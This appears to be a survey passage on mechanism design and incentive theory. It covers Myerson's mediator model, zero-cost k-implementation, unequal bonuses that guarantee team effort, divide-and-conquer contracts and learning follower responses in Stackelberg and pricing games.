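In 1982 Myerson published a formal model of a mediator who collects confidential reports from agents and privately recommends actions to them. The principal acts as the mediator and also makes its own decision, following probabilities it committed to in advance. A plan is incentive compatible if it is an equilibrium for all agents to report honestly and follow the recommendations they receive.

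The revelation principle extends to this model, so a planner can replace an institution in which agents lie about their types and ignore their instructions with one in which they report honestly and obey. The planner asks each agent for its type, works out what lie the agent would have told and what it would then have done, and recommends that action directly. As Myerson puts it, an agent who gained by deceiving this planner would have gained by deceiving itself in the original equilibrium.

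The planner has to guard against agents who both lie and disobey. Suppose that finishing a job costs a fit worker 1 and a sick worker 4. A plan pays 2 for finishing to workers who report that they are fit. It tells workers who report that they are sick to rest and pays them 0.5, plus another 3 if they finish the job anyway. A sick worker rests as told, since the extra 3 is less than the cost of finishing. A fit worker gets 1 by being honest and obedient, 0.5 by claiming to be sick and resting, and 0 by reporting fit and not working, but 2.5 by claiming to be sick and then finishing the job.

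Gan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agency*, write out the condition for one agent. Let π(x, a; θ) be the probability that the planner takes decision x and recommends action a after a report of θ, and let V(x, a; θ) be the agent's payoff. For every true type θ and every report θ′, the plan must satisfy

Σ π(x, a; θ) V(x, a; θ) ≥ Σ π(x, a; θ′) max_b V(x, b; θ),

where both sums run over all decisions and recommendations. The maximum on the right covers an agent who lies and then chooses whatever action b suits it best. It does not involve π, so the planner can calculate it beforehand. With finitely many types, decisions and actions, the best plan is therefore the solution of a linear program, as it was for the leader who could send signals.

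A payment can take infinitely many values, so contracts do not fit this version directly. Gan and colleagues extend it to any convex set of decisions, if the agent's payoff is linear in the decision and the planner's is concave. The planner needs only one decision for each pair of report and recommendation, because it could replace any mix of decisions with their average. An obedient agent would get the same payoff as before, and a disobedient one could get no more, because it could no longer tailor its action to each decision. The planner can compute the best plan in polynomial time.

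Sometimes there is no best plan. If payments have no upper limit, the planner may be able to keep improving a plan by making some recommendation rarer and its payment larger. Profit then approaches a ceiling that no plan reaches, though the algorithm of Gan and colleagues can find a plan that comes as close as the planner likes. *Existence of Optimal Mechanisms in Principal-Agent Problems* gives general conditions under which a best plan exists, and the result depends on letting the planner randomize.

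Randomization also makes the computation easier. *Open problem* (Conitzer 2026), first written in 2015, considers a fixed number of agents who have private types but no hidden actions. If the planner may use lotteries, it can find the best mechanism by solving a linear program. Without lotteries or payments, maximizing welfare is NP-hard even when only one agent makes a report. If payments are allowed and need not balance, the VCG mechanism solves the welfare problem directly. Conitzer posed as an open question whether a fast algorithm exists when payments must balance exactly, lotteries are ruled out, honest reporting is a dominant strategy, and no agent may lose by taking part.

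*Multi-Agent Contract Design beyond Binary Actions* (2024) constructs a case with several agents and hidden actions in which the best randomized contract is infinitely better for the planner than the best deterministic one.

Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2026), in *Matching Tasks to Agents*, found a case where randomization adds nothing. A firm has one task worth 1 and several contractors, each of whom privately knows its chance of success p and its cost of effort c. Without effort the task always fails. A contractor paid α for success expects pα − c = p(α − c/p) from working. Since p only scales this payoff, the contractor's choice among reports depends only on c/p, the smallest payment for which it would work.

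Under any mechanism that gets contractors to report their type honestly, a contractor's chance of getting the task cannot rise with its ratio of cost to success probability. Suppose a success is worth 1 to the firm, and a contractor either succeeds with probability 0.9 at a cost of 0.36 or with probability 0.5 at a cost of 0.1. If the firm knew the type, it could earn 0.54 from the first and 0.4 from the second. But the first type's ratio is 0.4 and the second's is 0.2, so the firm cannot choose the first more often than the second, even though the first is more profitable.

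Within this limit, the best mechanism scores each report and gives the task to the contractor with the highest positive score, much as in Myerson's optimal auction. This mechanism is fast to compute for any number of contractors, and the firm can make honest reporting a dominant strategy without losing expected profit. With N contractors and K possible types for each, the firm earns at least 1/(NK) of what it would earn if it could see the types but not the effort. In the worst case, it earns no more than a constant multiple of that fraction.

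With two tasks, a contractor has a separate ratio for each, so its types no longer have a single ranking. Bollini and colleagues give an example with two tasks and two contractors, each with two types, in which no best mechanism exists, again because the firm can always gain by making certain assignments rarer and paying more for them. For a fixed number of contractors, they give a fast algorithm that gets as close to the upper limit on the firm's payoff as the firm wants.

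## Making the wanted outcome the only one agents will choose

The collusion that defeats the pivot mechanism is also a Nash equilibrium of it, as is honest reporting. When agents 1 and 2, who value a project at 20 and 10, both report 100, the planner builds it at no charge to them, even though agent 3 loses 60. Neither agent 1 nor agent 2 can do better by changing its report alone. Agent 3 could stop the project only by claiming a loss of more than 200, and it would then pay 200 to avoid a loss of 60.

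### The best equilibrium and the worst

A rule partially implements a goal if at least one of its equilibria leads to an acceptable outcome. Weak implementation requires that an equilibrium exist and that every equilibrium lead to an acceptable outcome. Full implementation also requires that every acceptable outcome arise in some equilibrium. If only one outcome is acceptable, weak and full implementation are the same, and economists call this unique implementation. Novikov notes that partial implementation is usually enough for economists seeking the mechanism that maximizes revenue or welfare.

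A planner may care about its own payoff Φ instead of a fixed list of acceptable outcomes. If E(r) is the set of equilibria under rule r, the two ways of judging a rule, by its best equilibrium or its worst, are:

best-case value = max Φ(r, x) over all x in E(r)

guaranteed value = min Φ(r, x) over all x in E(r).

The contracts for hidden effort in earlier sections mostly maximized the best-case value, which the principal gets if agents choose the outcome the principal wants. With one agent, the principal can usually guarantee almost as much, because a tiny bonus breaks a tie. Novikov reports that tiny bonuses are also enough in the Soviet school's incentive problems with several agents, where the planner sees what each agent does. When several agents' effort is hidden, guaranteeing the wanted outcome can cost much more.

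### Promises the planner never has to pay

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) studies an outsider who cannot change the rules of a game, such as a network manager who cannot alter the protocols, forbid an action or fine anyone. The outsider can only promise the agents non-negative payments, which can depend on what all of them do.

In return, Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that agents avoid dominated actions. One action dominates another if it is at least as good for the agent whatever the others do, and strictly better in at least one case. This assumption would already rule out the lies in the pivot mechanism, because telling the truth dominates reporting 100. Promises implement a set of outcomes if agents who avoid dominated actions always produce an outcome in that set. The promises are a k-implementation if the planner then pays at most k in total.

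Suppose two agents each choose between a fast server and a slow one. An agent alone on the fast server gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same server, each gets half of what it would get there alone.

| | Agent 2 uses fast | Agent 2 uses slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 uses fast | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1 uses slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The agents do best by using different servers. There are two ways to do this, both Nash equilibria, and each agent prefers the one that gives it the fast server. In a third equilibrium, each agent chooses the fast server with probability 0.8, so they collide 68 per cent of the time and each has an expected payoff of only 3.6.

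The planner promises to pay 10 to agent 1 if both agents use the fast server, and 10 to agent 2 if both use the slow one.

| | Agent 2 uses fast | Agent 2 uses slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 uses fast | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1 uses slow | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

The fast server is now better for agent 1 whatever agent 2 does, and the slow server is better for agent 2 whatever agent 1 does. The agents therefore choose different servers, so neither promised payment comes due and the planner pays nothing.

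### The price of an outcome

The same method gives the cheapest promises for any single target. Let z_i be agent i's action in the target, and let b be any combination of actions by the others. Paying agent i for other actions would only make z_i less attractive, so the planner pays only for z_i. To make z_i dominant, the promise V_i must cover whatever agent i could gain by switching, for every b:

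V_i(z_i, b) ≥ max_x [u_i(x, b) − u_i(z_i, b)].

Once each agent has such a promise, they all play the target. The planner then pays only what it promised for that case. It can make its other promises as large as it likes, and setting one of them slightly above the minimum gives the agent the strict preference that dominance requires. If z_−i stands for what the others do in the target, the price is

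k(z) = Σ_i max_x [u_i(x, z_−i) − u_i(z_i, z_−i)].

This is the sum of what each agent could gain by deviating alone. At a Nash equilibrium every term is zero, and at any other outcome at least one is positive. A planner can therefore get an outcome for free exactly when it is already an equilibrium.

In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent could gain 2 by defecting when the other cooperates, so the price of mutual cooperation is 4. The planner promises each cooperator 2 if the other also cooperates, and slightly more than 1 if the other defects. Cooperation raises the agents' total payoff before payments from 2 to 6, a gain equal to the 4 the planner pays.

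Monderer and Tennenholtz extend the formula to games with continuous payoffs and closed, bounded ranges of actions, such as the shared channel. With both loads at 5, each user could gain 1.5625 by sending more, so the price of securing the social optimum is 3.125, slightly more than the 3 units of welfare that the users gain from it. A planner who could impose fines would not have to spend anything.

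The planner must see the agents' actions, and the agents must trust the planner's promises. If those promises never fall due, the agents never see the planner pay.

### Collusion and fairness

The promises of 10 work only if the agents act independently. On separate servers, they get 10 between them. If both use the fast server, they get 6 from the server and 10 from the planner, or 16 in total. Agent 1 could offer agent 2 a side payment of 4 to join it there. Agent 1 would then get 9 instead of 6, agent 2 would get 7 instead of 4, and the planner would lose 10.

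Smaller promises remove this temptation. The planner needs to promise agent 1 at least 1 and agent 2 at least 4. If it promises 2 and 5, each agent still has one choice that is strictly better whatever the other does. The agents would get a total of only 8 by sharing the fast server and 9 by sharing the slow one, so they have no reason to collude. But the planner has to know the payoffs fairly well to set its promises this precisely, whereas promises of 10 leave a wide margin for error.

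The chosen split also favours agent 1. To be fairer, the planner could toss a coin to decide which agent gets the fast server, announce the result and make the matching promises. Before the toss, each agent would expect a payoff of 5. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that a planner with a suitable randomizing device can implement any mixed or correlated equilibrium at no cost. When agents have private types, zero-cost implementation is generally impossible, though Monderer and Tennenholtz find an exception for certain VCG auctions.

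Finding the cheapest promises is also harder when the planner would accept any of several outcomes. Monderer and Tennenholtz stated that this problem is NP-hard, but later researchers found an error in the proof. Chen, Haydn and colleagues gave a correct proof in *Game Implementation* (2022), which holds even for two agents and a planner with no money to spend. For each unwanted action, the planner has to choose a wanted action that will dominate it, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. Chen and colleagues also repaired a flawed algorithm for games with few agents and few actions, and proved it correct for a large class of these games.

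### Hidden effort and unequal pay

A planner who sees only results cannot make promises like these. Suppose two workers each have one task, and a project succeeds only if both tasks are completed. A worker who makes an effort always completes the task, and one who shirks completes it half the time. The project therefore succeeds with probability 1 if both make an effort, ½ if only one does and ¼ if neither does. Effort costs a worker 1, and the planner can pay each worker only a bonus for success. *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2020) uses an example of this kind to explain a 2004 result by the economist Eyal Winter.

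A worker with a bonus of b whose colleague works will also work if

b − 1 ≥ ½b, so b must be at least 2.

If the colleague shirks, the worker will work only if

½b − 1 ≥ ¼b, so b must be at least 4.

With bonuses of 2 and 2, both working is an equilibrium in which each worker expects a payoff of 1. Both shirking is also an equilibrium, because each then expects 0.5 and would expect 0 from working alone. Raising both bonuses to 3 would make working strictly better for anyone who expected their colleague to work, but both shirking would still be an equilibrium.

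To rule out the outcome in which both workers shirk, the planner must give at least one of them a reason to work even if the other shirks. It offers one worker a bonus of just over 4 and the other just over 2. The better-paid worker will work whatever the other does, and the other knows this and so works too. Guaranteeing that both work costs just over 6 in total, instead of 4. Equal bonuses would have to be just over 4 each, or just over 8 in total, so the cheapest guarantee pays identical workers unequally.

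The guarantee is worth paying for only if the planner thinks joint shirking is likely enough. Suppose success is worth 20 to the planner. Bonuses of 2 and 2 leave it 16 if both agents work but only 4 on average if both shirk, while the unequal bonuses leave it almost 14 for certain. If the planner believes that bonuses of 2 and 2 would lead to either joint effort or joint shirking, it should pay for the guarantee when it puts the chance of joint shirking above about one in six.

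In his lectures *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2024), Winter describes the solution for any number of workers. Let q be the chance that a shirker completes the task and c the cost of effort. In a team of n, a worker who expects k of the others to work is indifferent at a bonus of

v(k) = c / (q^(n−k−1) · (1 − q)).

The planner pays one worker just over v(0), the next just over v(1), and so on. With three workers, q = ½ and c = 1, the bonuses are about 8, 4 and 2. With ten workers they add up to about 2,046, whereas bonuses of 2 each, which make joint effort an equilibrium but not the only one, add up to 20. Few planners would pay that much more to guarantee joint effort, although without the guarantee all ten workers might shirk, and the chance of success would then be less than one in a thousand.

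When workers are identical, any of them can be given the largest bonus, but even a tiny difference between them determines who should get it. In Winter's example, three workers have effort costs of 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002. The cheapest bonuses that guarantee all three will work are about 8, 4 and 2, with the largest going to the worker whose effort costs least. An outsider comparing their pay might easily conclude that the employer was prejudiced.

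The inequality comes from increasing returns, which means each worker adds more to the chance of success when more of the others work. Winter proved that all the cheapest guarantees pay every worker a different amount if and only if returns are increasing. If each worker instead adds less as more colleagues work, a bonus that is enough when everyone works is more than enough when some shirk, so the planner can rule out shirking at no extra cost.

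### Letting workers talk, watch or guess

The unequal bonuses guard against the workers failing to coordinate. With bonuses of 2 and 2, both workers prefer joint effort, which gives them 1 each instead of 0.5. Winter shows that if workers can agree to change their behaviour together, equal bonuses are enough under increasing returns. Communication between agents helps the planner here, but in the two-server game it let the agents collect the 10.

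The planner can pay even less if the workers act in turn and the second sees what the first did. With a bonus of just over 2, the second worker works if the first did and shirks otherwise. The first worker therefore expects b − 1 from working but only ¼b from shirking, because the second would shirk too, and so works for any bonus b above 4/3. The two bonuses total about 3.33, less than the 4 needed to make joint effort one equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

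If the workers cannot see each other's effort, the planner may gain by hiding their pay. Winter's result assumes that everyone knows everyone's bonus. Halac and colleagues let the planner make private offers. Suppose worker 1 is equally likely to receive an offer of just over 4 or just over 2, and worker 2 knows the odds but not the offer. Worker 2 can be sure that worker 1 works at least half the time, which is enough to make worker 2 work for a bonus of just over 2.67. Worker 1 can follow this reasoning, so worker 1 works even for the smaller bonus. The average cost falls from about 6 to about 5.67.

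The planner can bring the total arbitrarily close to 5.33, with each bonus close to 2.67, by making both workers uncertain about who has the stronger incentive. More generally, Halac and colleagues prove that when offers are private, paying identical workers unequally is strictly worse for the planner. The chance that one worker has a high bonus reassures the other. This reassurance is worth most to a worker who is pessimistic about the other's effort, so partly reassuring both is cheaper than completely reassuring one.

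The advantage disappears if workers can show each other their contracts, which may be one reason many firms discourage employees from discussing pay. The planner must also commit to the odds. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, study a planner whose private offers must themselves be part of an equilibrium. They find that the planner cannot win agents over one by one if an agent who receives a surprising offer does not change its beliefs about the offers to others, because a generous offer to one agent cannot reassure another who never sees it.

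A firm may also be able to redesign the work. Hatakeyama (2025), in *Incentives and discrimination*, gives the example of Alice and Bob, two consultants who must produce an analysis and a report. The chance of success equals the completed share of whichever task is less complete. If Alice does the whole analysis and Bob the whole report, neither person's effort improves the chance of success unless the other also works, so no bonus can rule out joint shirking. If each does half of each task, each person's effort adds ½ to the chance of success whatever the other does. With an effort cost of 1, bonuses of just over 2 each then make working the better choice for both. Hatakeyama proves that a firm free to choose from a broad range of technologies would choose one for which equal bonuses are the cheapest way to guarantee that everyone works. A firm whose tasks are hard to divide might not have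 this option.

### Divide and conquer

Unequal offers can also be the cheapest way to guarantee the wanted outcome when the principal sees every action. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) develops a general model of a principal who makes offers to several agents, where each agent's payoff depends on how many others accept. The model covers cases such as takeovers, debt restructuring and exclusive contracts. In *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, Segal (2003) asks what changes if the principal cannot choose which equilibrium the agents play, or cannot offer them different terms.

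Halac (2024), in *Contracting for Coordination*, gives an example with two agents. Accepting an offer costs an agent 1 if the other also accepts and 2 if the other refuses, while refusing costs nothing. If the planner offers each agent 1, joint acceptance and joint refusal are both equilibria. If the planner instead offers one agent just over 2 and the other just over 1, joint acceptance is the only equilibrium. The first agent gains by accepting whatever the second does, and the second, knowing this, gains by accepting too.

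With more agents, the planner puts them in an order and offers each just enough to accept if everyone earlier in the order accepts and everyone later refuses. If agents are more willing to accept when others do, some scheme of this form is the cheapest way to rule out every other equilibrium. The order can change the total the planner pays. In an example from Halac's lecture, a firm wants to raise 10 from a small investor and 20 from a large one, who could each earn 10 per cent elsewhere. The chance that the project succeeds is the amount raised divided by 30, and the firm pays a return only if it succeeds. If the large investor comes first, that investor's money alone gives the project a two-thirds chance of success, so the firm must offer 15 per cent. It can then offer the small investor 10 per cent, for a total return of 4. In the reverse order, it must offer the small investor 30 per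 cent and the large one 10 per cent, for a total of 5.

The agents may be worse off as a group after accepting such offers. Suppose a monopolist wants two buyers to sign contracts that forbid them to buy from a rival, as in one of the applications that Segal lists. The rival will enter the market only if neither buyer signs, and its entry would be worth 10 to each buyer. The monopolist pays one buyer just over 10 to sign. The rival will then stay out whatever the other buyer does, so that buyer signs for almost nothing. Together the buyers receive about 10 and lose the 20 that the rival's entry would have been worth to them.

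The divide-and-conquer offers cost more than the k-implementation because they depend only on the agent's own action. In Halac's two-agent example, a planner could promise each agent 1 if both accept and slightly more than 2 if it accepts alone. Accepting would then be dominant for both, and the planner would pay 2 in total instead of 3. Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, notes that offers which depend on other agents' actions make it easy to secure a unique equilibrium in most such models, but that many real planners can only make separate offers. Segal also found that schemes which depend on all the agents' responses become less effective in large groups if agents sometimes fail to respond by accident, because some accidents are almost certain with enough agents and no single refusal then makes much difference to the outcome.

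Chan asks what a planner should offer if it does not know which equilibrium the agents will play. In Halac's example, an optimistic planner would offer 1 and 1. A less optimistic one might expect each agent to choose as if the other were equally likely to accept or refuse. Accepting then costs each agent 1.5 on average, so the planner would have to offer each of them 1.5, or 3 in total. The divide-and-conquer offers also total 3, and they work however pessimistic the agents are.

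Chan proves a general version of this result for games with a weighted potential, where each agent's gain from changing its action is a fixed multiple of the change in a common function. Divide-and-conquer offers are optimal if the agents play the equilibrium with the highest potential, and under any more pessimistic assumption about what they will play. A planner can therefore use these offers without knowing exactly how pessimistic to be. But if the planner has good reason to expect a better equilibrium, the offers may pay too much.

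### When every equilibrium is nearly as good as the best

A planner could look for a contract under which every equilibrium is reasonably good, instead of insisting on a unique equilibrium. Dütting, Ezra and colleagues study this in *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (2025), for teams with hidden actions where the planner pays each agent a share of the reward. The equilibria they consider include coarse correlated equilibria, in which a mediator recommends actions and no agent would gain by ignoring the mediator and always playing one fixed action. This condition is weaker than correlated equilibrium, which also requires that no agent gain by deviating after hearing its recommendation. Coarse correlated equilibria matter partly because the average behaviour of agents who learn by experience can approach one.

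The lifting theorem compares the planner's payoff in the best coarse correlated equilibrium under any contract with the payoff in the best equilibrium where nobody randomizes. If the reward is submodular, meaning that an action adds less when the team is already doing more, the first payoff is at most a constant factor higher than the second, and the constant does not depend on the team's size. The theorem also covers XOS rewards, a broader class defined by several fixed lists that each assign a value to every action. The reward for a set of actions is the highest total that any of the lists gives that set.

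The proof uses a potential for the agents' game,

Φ(S) = f(S) − Σ_i c(S_i)/α_i,

where f(S) is the reward from the set of actions S and c(S_i) is the cost of agent i's part of it. In any coarse correlated equilibrium, each agent expects at least as much as it would get by doing nothing. Its expected cost divided by its share is therefore no more than what its actions add to the expected reward. For submodular and XOS rewards, these additions sum to no more than the whole reward, so the expected potential cannot be negative. If the planner doubles all the shares, the cost terms halve, and the expected potential of the same behaviour is now at least half of the expected reward. The set of actions with the highest potential does at least as well. It is also a Nash equilibrium, and its reward is at least as large as its potential.

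Doubling the shares could leave the planner with nothing if the contract already gives away most of the reward. The rest of the proof deals with such contracts by having the planner pay only some of the agents, or just one who contributes most of the value.

The lifting theorem shows only that a good equilibrium exists. When rewards are submodular, the robustness theorem also limits how bad the other equilibria can be. Given any contract and any Nash equilibrium of it in which no agent randomizes, a fast algorithm finds another contract under which every coarse correlated equilibrium gives the planner at least a constant fraction of the original payoff. Together with the earlier fast algorithm for submodular teams, the two theorems let a planner compute a contract whose worst coarse correlated equilibrium gives the planner a payoff within a constant factor of the best achievable in any such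 equilibrium under any contract. The constant may still be large enough to matter to a real firm.

For XOS rewards, no such guarantee is possible in general, even if the planner considers only equilibria in which agents don't randomize. For the broader class of subadditive rewards, where the whole is never worth more than the sum of its parts, the lifting theorem fails as well. The planner's payoff in the best randomized equilibrium can exceed its payoff in the best non-randomized one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of agents.

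Bad equilibria can survive even when agents' work has increasing returns, meaning that each agent adds more when others work. Dütting and colleagues prove that in this case, if each agent either works or does not, the planner gains nothing from coarse correlated equilibria over the best equilibrium without randomizing. But suppose a project has value only if Alice does the whole analysis and Bob the whole report, and the effort costs each of them a tenth of that value. If each receives a share of just over a tenth, there is an equilibrium in which both work and the planner keeps almost 0.8 of the value. Whatever the shares, though, there is also an equilibrium in which both shirk and the planner gets nothing.

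## Learning agents' payoffs from their responses

The bonuses that guaranteed joint effort depended on each worker's cost of effort. A planner that does not know these costs can ask agents to report them, using the mechanisms described earlier, or it can announce a rule, watch how the agents respond and choose a better rule next time. Learning from responses requires no reports, but it takes time, and the planner will use some poor rules along the way. The methods in this section assume that agents respond sincerely, meaning that each does what is best for it under the current rule without trying to influence later ones.

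### Finding where a follower switches

In Conitzer's game, the leader plays U with probability p, and the follower chooses R if p is below ½ and L if it is above. A leader who knows this can get a payoff of about 2.5. Suppose instead that the leader knows only its own payoffs. It commits to D and sees the follower choose R, then commits to U and sees the follower choose L. The follower's expected payoffs from L and R both change at a constant rate as p rises, so the follower switches only once, at some p between 0 and 1.

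The leader can find the switching point by bisection. It first tries p = ½. If the follower chooses L, the switching point is no higher than ½, and the leader tries ¼. If the follower chooses R, the leader tries ¾. Each trial halves the interval that contains the switching point, so after ten trials the interval is 1/1024 wide. The leader then commits to the lower end, where it knows the follower chooses R. The leader gets 2 + p when the follower plays R, so its payoff is within 1/1024 of the Stackelberg payoff.

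Ten trials can reveal the exact switching point if the leader knows that the follower's payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to 10. The switching point must then be a fraction with a denominator of 20 or less. Two different fractions of this kind are at least 1/380 apart, so the final interval can contain only one. The number of trials needed grows in proportion to the number of digits in the payoffs.

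The leader never learns the follower's exact payoffs, because multiplying them all by ten would not change the follower's choices. It would not change the leader's best commitment either.

The leader also loses payoff during the trials, and its regret is the total loss compared with using the best commitment in every round. If the follower plays L at exactly ½, the leader makes its other nine trials below ½, the follower answers each with R, and the regret over all ten is about 2.5. If the follower plays R at ½, the leader makes the other nine trials above ½, the follower answers each with L, and the regret is about 17.5. The leader loses almost nothing in a round when it sets p slightly too low but about 2 when it sets p slightly too high, so a leader who cares about its payoff while learning has a reason to approach the switching point from below.

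### Games with more actions

If the leader has three actions, its mixtures form a triangle, and the follower's responses divide the triangle into regions with straight edges. In general, the follower is indifferent between actions b and b′ when

Σ_a p_a [u_2(a, b) − u_2(a, b′)] = 0.

This equation describes a hyperplane, which generalizes a line or plane to any number of dimensions. Once the leader knows the regions, it can find its best commitment by solving one linear program for each region, as it would if it knew the follower's payoffs.

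*The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues, 2024) traces the search for these boundaries to a 2009 paper by Letchford and colleagues. In that paper's method, the leader takes two mixtures that produce different responses and bisects the line between them until it finds a point on a boundary. It then searches along short lines around that point for enough other points to determine the whole boundary. In the worst case, the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of leader actions and with the number of bits needed to write down the payoffs.

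In 2019 Peng and colleagues removed the exponential dependence on the number of bits. Their algorithm keeps an outer estimate of each region and tests the estimate's corners. The regions are convex, so if the follower gives the same response at every corner, it gives that response everywhere inside. But there can be many corners to test, at most 1,771 with 3 leader actions and 20 follower actions, and at most about 138 billion with 20 of each. Peng and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in the number of trials when both players' numbers of actions increase. If either number stays fixed, the number of trials grows only polynomially.

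Bacchiocchi and colleagues found that the 2019 algorithm assumes that an indifferent follower breaks ties in whatever way the algorithm requires, and that no nonempty region is extremely small. It also lets the leader draw mixtures at random with unlimited precision. A mixture drawn this way can lie so close to a boundary that bisection takes exponentially many trials to separate the two.

The algorithm in the 2024 paper doesn't need these assumptions, and it still takes at most polynomially many trials when either player's number of actions is fixed. The leader draws only mixtures with a limited number of digits. The limit is chosen to keep the searches short without making the algorithm too likely to get stuck. The algorithm tests a point slightly inside a corner, because the follower may be indifferent at the corner itself. In Conitzer's game, it would try 0.499 instead of ½.

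### When the follower changes from round to round

Bisection works because even a bad trial shows the leader which way to move. This may not be true if the leader meets a different type of follower each time. Suppose the follower has three actions, a, b and c, and the leader benefits only from c. Two equally common types both play c only if p falls in an interval of width 1/1000. Below the interval, type 1 plays a and type 2 plays b, and above it they swap.

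A leader who sees only the actions will see a and b equally often on both sides of the slice, so it can't tell from a failed trial whether p was too high or too low. If any of a thousand slices could be the right one, it will need about 500 trials on average. If it also learns the follower's type after each round, it can tell that p was too high whenever type 1 plays b, so ten trials are enough.

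*Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) uses a construction of this kind to prove that if payoffs take L bits to write down, a leader who sees only actions has regret of at least the order of 2^(2L) in some games with only a few actions and types. For 32-bit payoffs, this is about 18 billion billion. The result is for the worst case, and an actual population of followers might give a leader more clues.

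Earlier work had avoided the problem by assuming that the leader knows the payoffs of every possible type and only has to learn how common each one is. For an airport, this would mean knowing which targets every possible attacker prefers. Bollini and colleagues instead assume that the leader learns the type after each round but starts with no knowledge of any type's payoffs. Their algorithm works in stages, each with a tolerance ε half as large as the last. In each stage, the leader

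- estimates how common the types are, which takes about 1/ε² rounds;
- finds the response regions of the types that appear at least a fraction ε of the time;
- discards the commitments that now look clearly worse than the best.

Learning about rare types would take too long, and ignoring them lowers the leader's payoff only slightly because they seldom appear. After T rounds, the regret is on the order of √T, apart from logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the size of the game. The leader's average loss per round therefore roughly halves each time the number of rounds quadruples.

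### What the channel's users reveal

When agents can choose any action in a range, each response contains more information than a choice between L and R. A user of the shared channel increases its load until its marginal gain equals the price. If the user stops at 4 units when the price is 5, the planner learns that the user's marginal gain at 4 units is 5.

Suppose the planner knows that each user's payoff has the form

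u_i = v·x_i − c·x_i² − k·x_i·x_j

but does not know the value of traffic v, the user's own cost c or the interference k. At an equilibrium,

v − 2c·x_i − k·x_j = the price charged to user i.

The planner charges both users nothing and sees loads of 6 and 6. It then charges both 5 and sees loads of 4 and 4. These observations imply that v = 15 and 2c + k = 2.5, but they don't separate c from k. Other equal prices won't help, because the two loads will always be equal and the planner will see only the combined effect of c and k. The table shows three possibilities that fit both observations.

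| Own cost c | Interference k | Loads if both pay 0 | Loads if both pay 5 | Loads if only user 1 pays 3 | Best price for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0 | 6 and 6 | 4 and 4 | 4.8 and 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6 and 6 | 4 and 4 | 4.4 and 6.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 6 and 6 | 4 and 4 | 2.4 and 8.4 | 4.3 |

The best price could be anything from zero to more than 4, depending on how much of the combined effect is interference. The planner can find out by charging user 1 alone a price of 3. User 1's load falls to 4.4, and user 2's rises to 6.4 although its price has not changed. User 2's increase is a quarter of user 1's reduction, so k must be a quarter of 2c. Together with 2c + k = 2.5, this gives c = 1 and k = ½. The same three trials would be enough even if the users had different payoffs, because each user's responses give three equations for its three unknowns.

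But responses reveal only the parts of a payoff that affect the agent's own choice. Suppose each unit that user 1 sends also lowers user 2's payoff by 1, whatever user 2 does, and vice versa. Neither user can avoid this loss by changing its own load, so all the loads in the table stay the same. The best loads are now about 4.67 instead of 5, and the price that produces them is about 3.33, but the planner couldn't discover this by experimenting with prices. Vasileiou and colleagues leave such terms out of their model because they don't influence behaviour, and assume the planner already knows its target. A planner can learn from responses how to reach a target, but may need other information to choose the right one.

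### Probing and using what has been learned

In practice, observations are noisy, so three trials are not enough, and the planner usually wants to move the agents toward its target while it is still learning. *Adaptive Incentive Design* (Ratliff and Fiez, 2018) combines learning with steering the agents. It assumes that each agent's cost is a weighted sum of functions the planner knows, with weights the planner does not know. In each round, the planner compares the agents' response with the one predicted from its current estimates of the weights, and adjusts the estimates to reduce the error. The planner then sets payments that would make its target an equilibrium if the new estimates were correct.

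Without noise, the estimated weights in the standard version of this method converge to the true ones exponentially fast, as long as the observations stay varied enough to determine every weight. Control engineers call this condition persistent excitation. It conflicts with the planner's goal, because once the channel's users have settled at loads of 5 and 5, each new round repeats the same observation.

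Ratliff and Fiez found signs of this problem in a simulated game where each of two players wants to choose an angle close to zero but far from the other's. One of the planner's two estimates appeared not to converge, probably because the observations had stopped varying enough. When they added a penalty for large incentives, both estimates converged, but the game now had two stable equilibria, only one of which was the planner's target.

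A planner can sometimes reach its target well before it has learned the agents' payoffs. In another simulation, a regulator wanted two competing firms to set prices of 5 and 7. The prices reached these levels almost immediately, apart from random variation, but the regulator's estimates of the firms' revenue functions took much longer to converge. Larger random shocks to the economy sped up the learning because they made the firms' behaviour more varied. In further simulations, the regulator steered the prices to their targets even though it used the wrong family of functions to describe the firms.

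Vasileiou and colleagues showed that the planner does not need to keep the observations varied all the time. Their planner switches between probing and using its estimates. In round t, it checks how much information its past probes have given it about the parameters it knows least well. If this is below a threshold proportional to

t^γ log t, with γ between ½ and 1,

the planner probes by drawing a random price for each agent, and updates its estimates from the responses. Otherwise, it charges the prices that would be right if its estimates were correct.

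Some random prices produce uninformative responses. A price of 15 or more reduces a channel user's load to zero, which shows only that the price was too high. The planner cannot know beforehand which prices will be informative, but it can recognise an uninformative response because the load is at the edge of its range. It ignores these responses, and Vasileiou and colleagues prove that prices drawn from a normal distribution still produce enough informative ones.

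With γ = ½, the number of probes grows in proportion to √t log t. If the constant of proportionality were 1, the planner would probe in about 9 per cent of the first 10,000 rounds and 1.4 per cent of the first million. The squared estimation error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, so the error is guaranteed to shrink only as fast as t^(−1/4), and the planner may need 16 times as many rounds to halve it. A higher γ makes the planner probe more often, so it learns faster but loses more while learning.

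Vasileiou and colleagues measure regret as the sum, over all rounds, of the squared difference between the actual social cost and the lowest possible one. With γ = ½, this sum grows no faster than √t log t. Squaring makes small losses count for less, so the guarantee looks better than it would for ordinary losses. Those could add up to about t^(3/4), apart from a logarithmic factor, though their average per round still tends to zero.

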